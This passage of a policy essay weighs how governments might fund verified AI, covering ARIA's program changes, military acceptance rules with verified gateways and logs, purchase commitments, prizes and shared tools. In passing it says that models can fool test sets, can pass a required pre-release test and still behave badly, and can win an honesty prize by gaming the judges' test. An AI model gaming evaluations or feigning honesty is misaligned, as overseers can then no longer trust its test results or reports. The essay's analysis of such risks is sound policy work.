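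ARIA canceled the award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, said commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Funding a dedicated team therefore seemed much less worthwhile to him, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

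ARIA then also cancelled a planned second round of demonstrations in physical systems, such as energy networks. The round was meant to show that AI restricted to a task and backed by guarantees would be much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available. On the program's page, Ammann and her colleagues write that events had disproved this assumption, so they moved the demonstrations to cybersecurity. The first-round projects could still finish. The team on one of them had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

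By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for verified security software on a rolling basis and reviewing them every quarter. Dalrymple's leading idea had been a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air-traffic control, which now use the internet to send data they once sent over dedicated wires. Kathleen Fisher, who helped run HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

Grants can therefore buy verified software around a model, as they did in HACMS. They can also fund research on error rates and general conduct, but developers are free to ignore the results. ARIA's changes suggest that a grant of tens of millions of pounds is too small to steer a technology on which companies spend billions. ARIA may have more influence through its tools, which it will release as open source. Dalrymple expects frontier developers to use them in training, because a proof checker is harder for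 a model to fool than a set of tests. If he is right, ARIA's money will also improve individual outputs, such as patches that come with proofs.

ARIA has not settled who will maintain the tools after 2027. Ammann lists this among the program's open questions, along with how verified products will reach real users. DARPA has been working on getting verified products to users since HACMS ended.

### Rules, purchase commitments, prizes and shared tools

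An acceptance rule could require every AI agent on a sensitive military network to run behind a verified gateway and keep a verified log. The Pentagon could check compliance with a proof checker and a red team, and the "any lawful use" clause shows that it is willing to put a uniform condition in all its AI contracts. It could also refuse AI-written patches that lack a proof. A rule on error rates would work only where the military has enough independent test cases, which it may have for maintenance reports but not for rare combat events.

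Such a rule is poorly suited to a model's general conduct, because a supplier would have to show compliance through documents and tests it had largely chosen itself. A government could instead regulate the supplier's own conduct. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that companies can report and independent auditors can verify. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company ran a required test before release. This would be useful, but the model might pass and still behave badly later.

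In an advance purchase commitment, the state promises to buy a set amount at a set price from anyone whose product meets a specification. Several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines in 2009. The promise raises q, the chance that a company receives the state's money. If it raised the gateway company's chance of receiving the state's $20 million from 50% to 80%, the company's expected gain would rise from $4 million to $10 million.

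The commitment to buy has to be binding, or suppliers will discount it as they learned to discount the Orange Book's promises. American agencies generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet provided, so Congress would have to set the money aside first. The specification must also be precise enough that neither side can dispute whether a product meets it. Such a commitment suits gateways and logs, and it could suit a low error rate on a fixed task if an independent body kept the test cases secret. It would not help much with the redesigned model, because a promise to buy does not make an unknown technique more likely to work.

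Prizes work best for individual outputs. The state could publish a thousand old software routines from its weapons, each with a specification, and pay for every repaired version that comes with a proof. It would not have to guess which team was best, and a proof checker could check the entries. In 2025, DARPA awarded $4 million to the winner of a related contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. But a prize gives the winner no reason to maintain its work afterward, and a prize for honesty would reward the model that was best at passing the judges' test, whether or not it was honest.

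Public funding makes most sense for shared tools that everyone benefits from but nobody wants to pay for. Companies worldwide rely on open-source libraries, but a library's maintainers would bear most of the cost of verifying it. astrangeattractor calls this a free-rider problem and points out that AI only partly solves it, since someone must pay for even a cheap proof. Old government software has a similar problem. Many state systems are written in COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and each vendor added its own extensions. In the 1990s, researchers who tried to define COBOL's meaning mathematically covered about 40% of the language, and no single vendor has much reason to complete the work.

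A shared tool can also go unused. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for securing internet connections, but most developers kept using the unverified OpenSSL. Applications written for OpenSSL must be partly rewritten to work with miTLS, so a state that funds such tools should also pay to make them compatible with what people already use. This spending could support the software around models and checks on individual outputs. Shared collections of test cases would help measure error rates.

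The June order has a narrower purpose. It directs officials to see whether existing grant programs have money for AI that finds vulnerabilities, and it sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. This is sensible because attackers can exploit today's bugs long before anyone proves the software correct. But it continues the find-and-patch approach that Fisher criticized at DARPA.

### Objections to using defense money

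Some people object that military money for reliable AI will mostly produce better weapons. The objection is strongest for autonomous weapons that commanders do not yet trust, because evidence that a weapon works might decide whether they use it at all. But the Pentagon is already adopting AI without waiting for such evidence. It has made generative AI available to its 3 million personnel and created a board to remove requirements that cause delay. Where commanders would field a system anyway, verification makes it less likely to fail or fall into an enemy's hands. A state could reduce the problem by funding general tools through a civilian body such as ARIA, though it could not prevent the military from using the results.

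Companies may also learn to satisfy the rule without making their products safe. Products evaluated under the Common Criteria did no better under attack than others, and a frontier developer could write a long safety case as easily as an operating-system vendor wrote design documents. A machine-checked proof is much harder to fake, but a supplier can choose to prove something trivial. The buyer should therefore write or at least review the specification, then pay a red team to attack the finished system, as DARPA and ARIA have done. Nobody can write a specification for an AI system's general conduct, so the problem remains there, and a certificate might do more harm than good if it persuaded officials to stop looking for problems.

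The last objection is that private customers already pay for reliability. AI companies and investors financed the recent fall in the cost of proof without military orders, and ARIA gave up training its own models because industry was reaching the same goal sooner. So the state probably doesn't need to pay for AI that is good at writing proofs. But customers pay mainly for reliability that they notice and that protects them. A bank will pay for an agent that doesn't lose its money, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop thieves from stealing the model and attacking someone else, and it won't pay to verify the software in an old warship.
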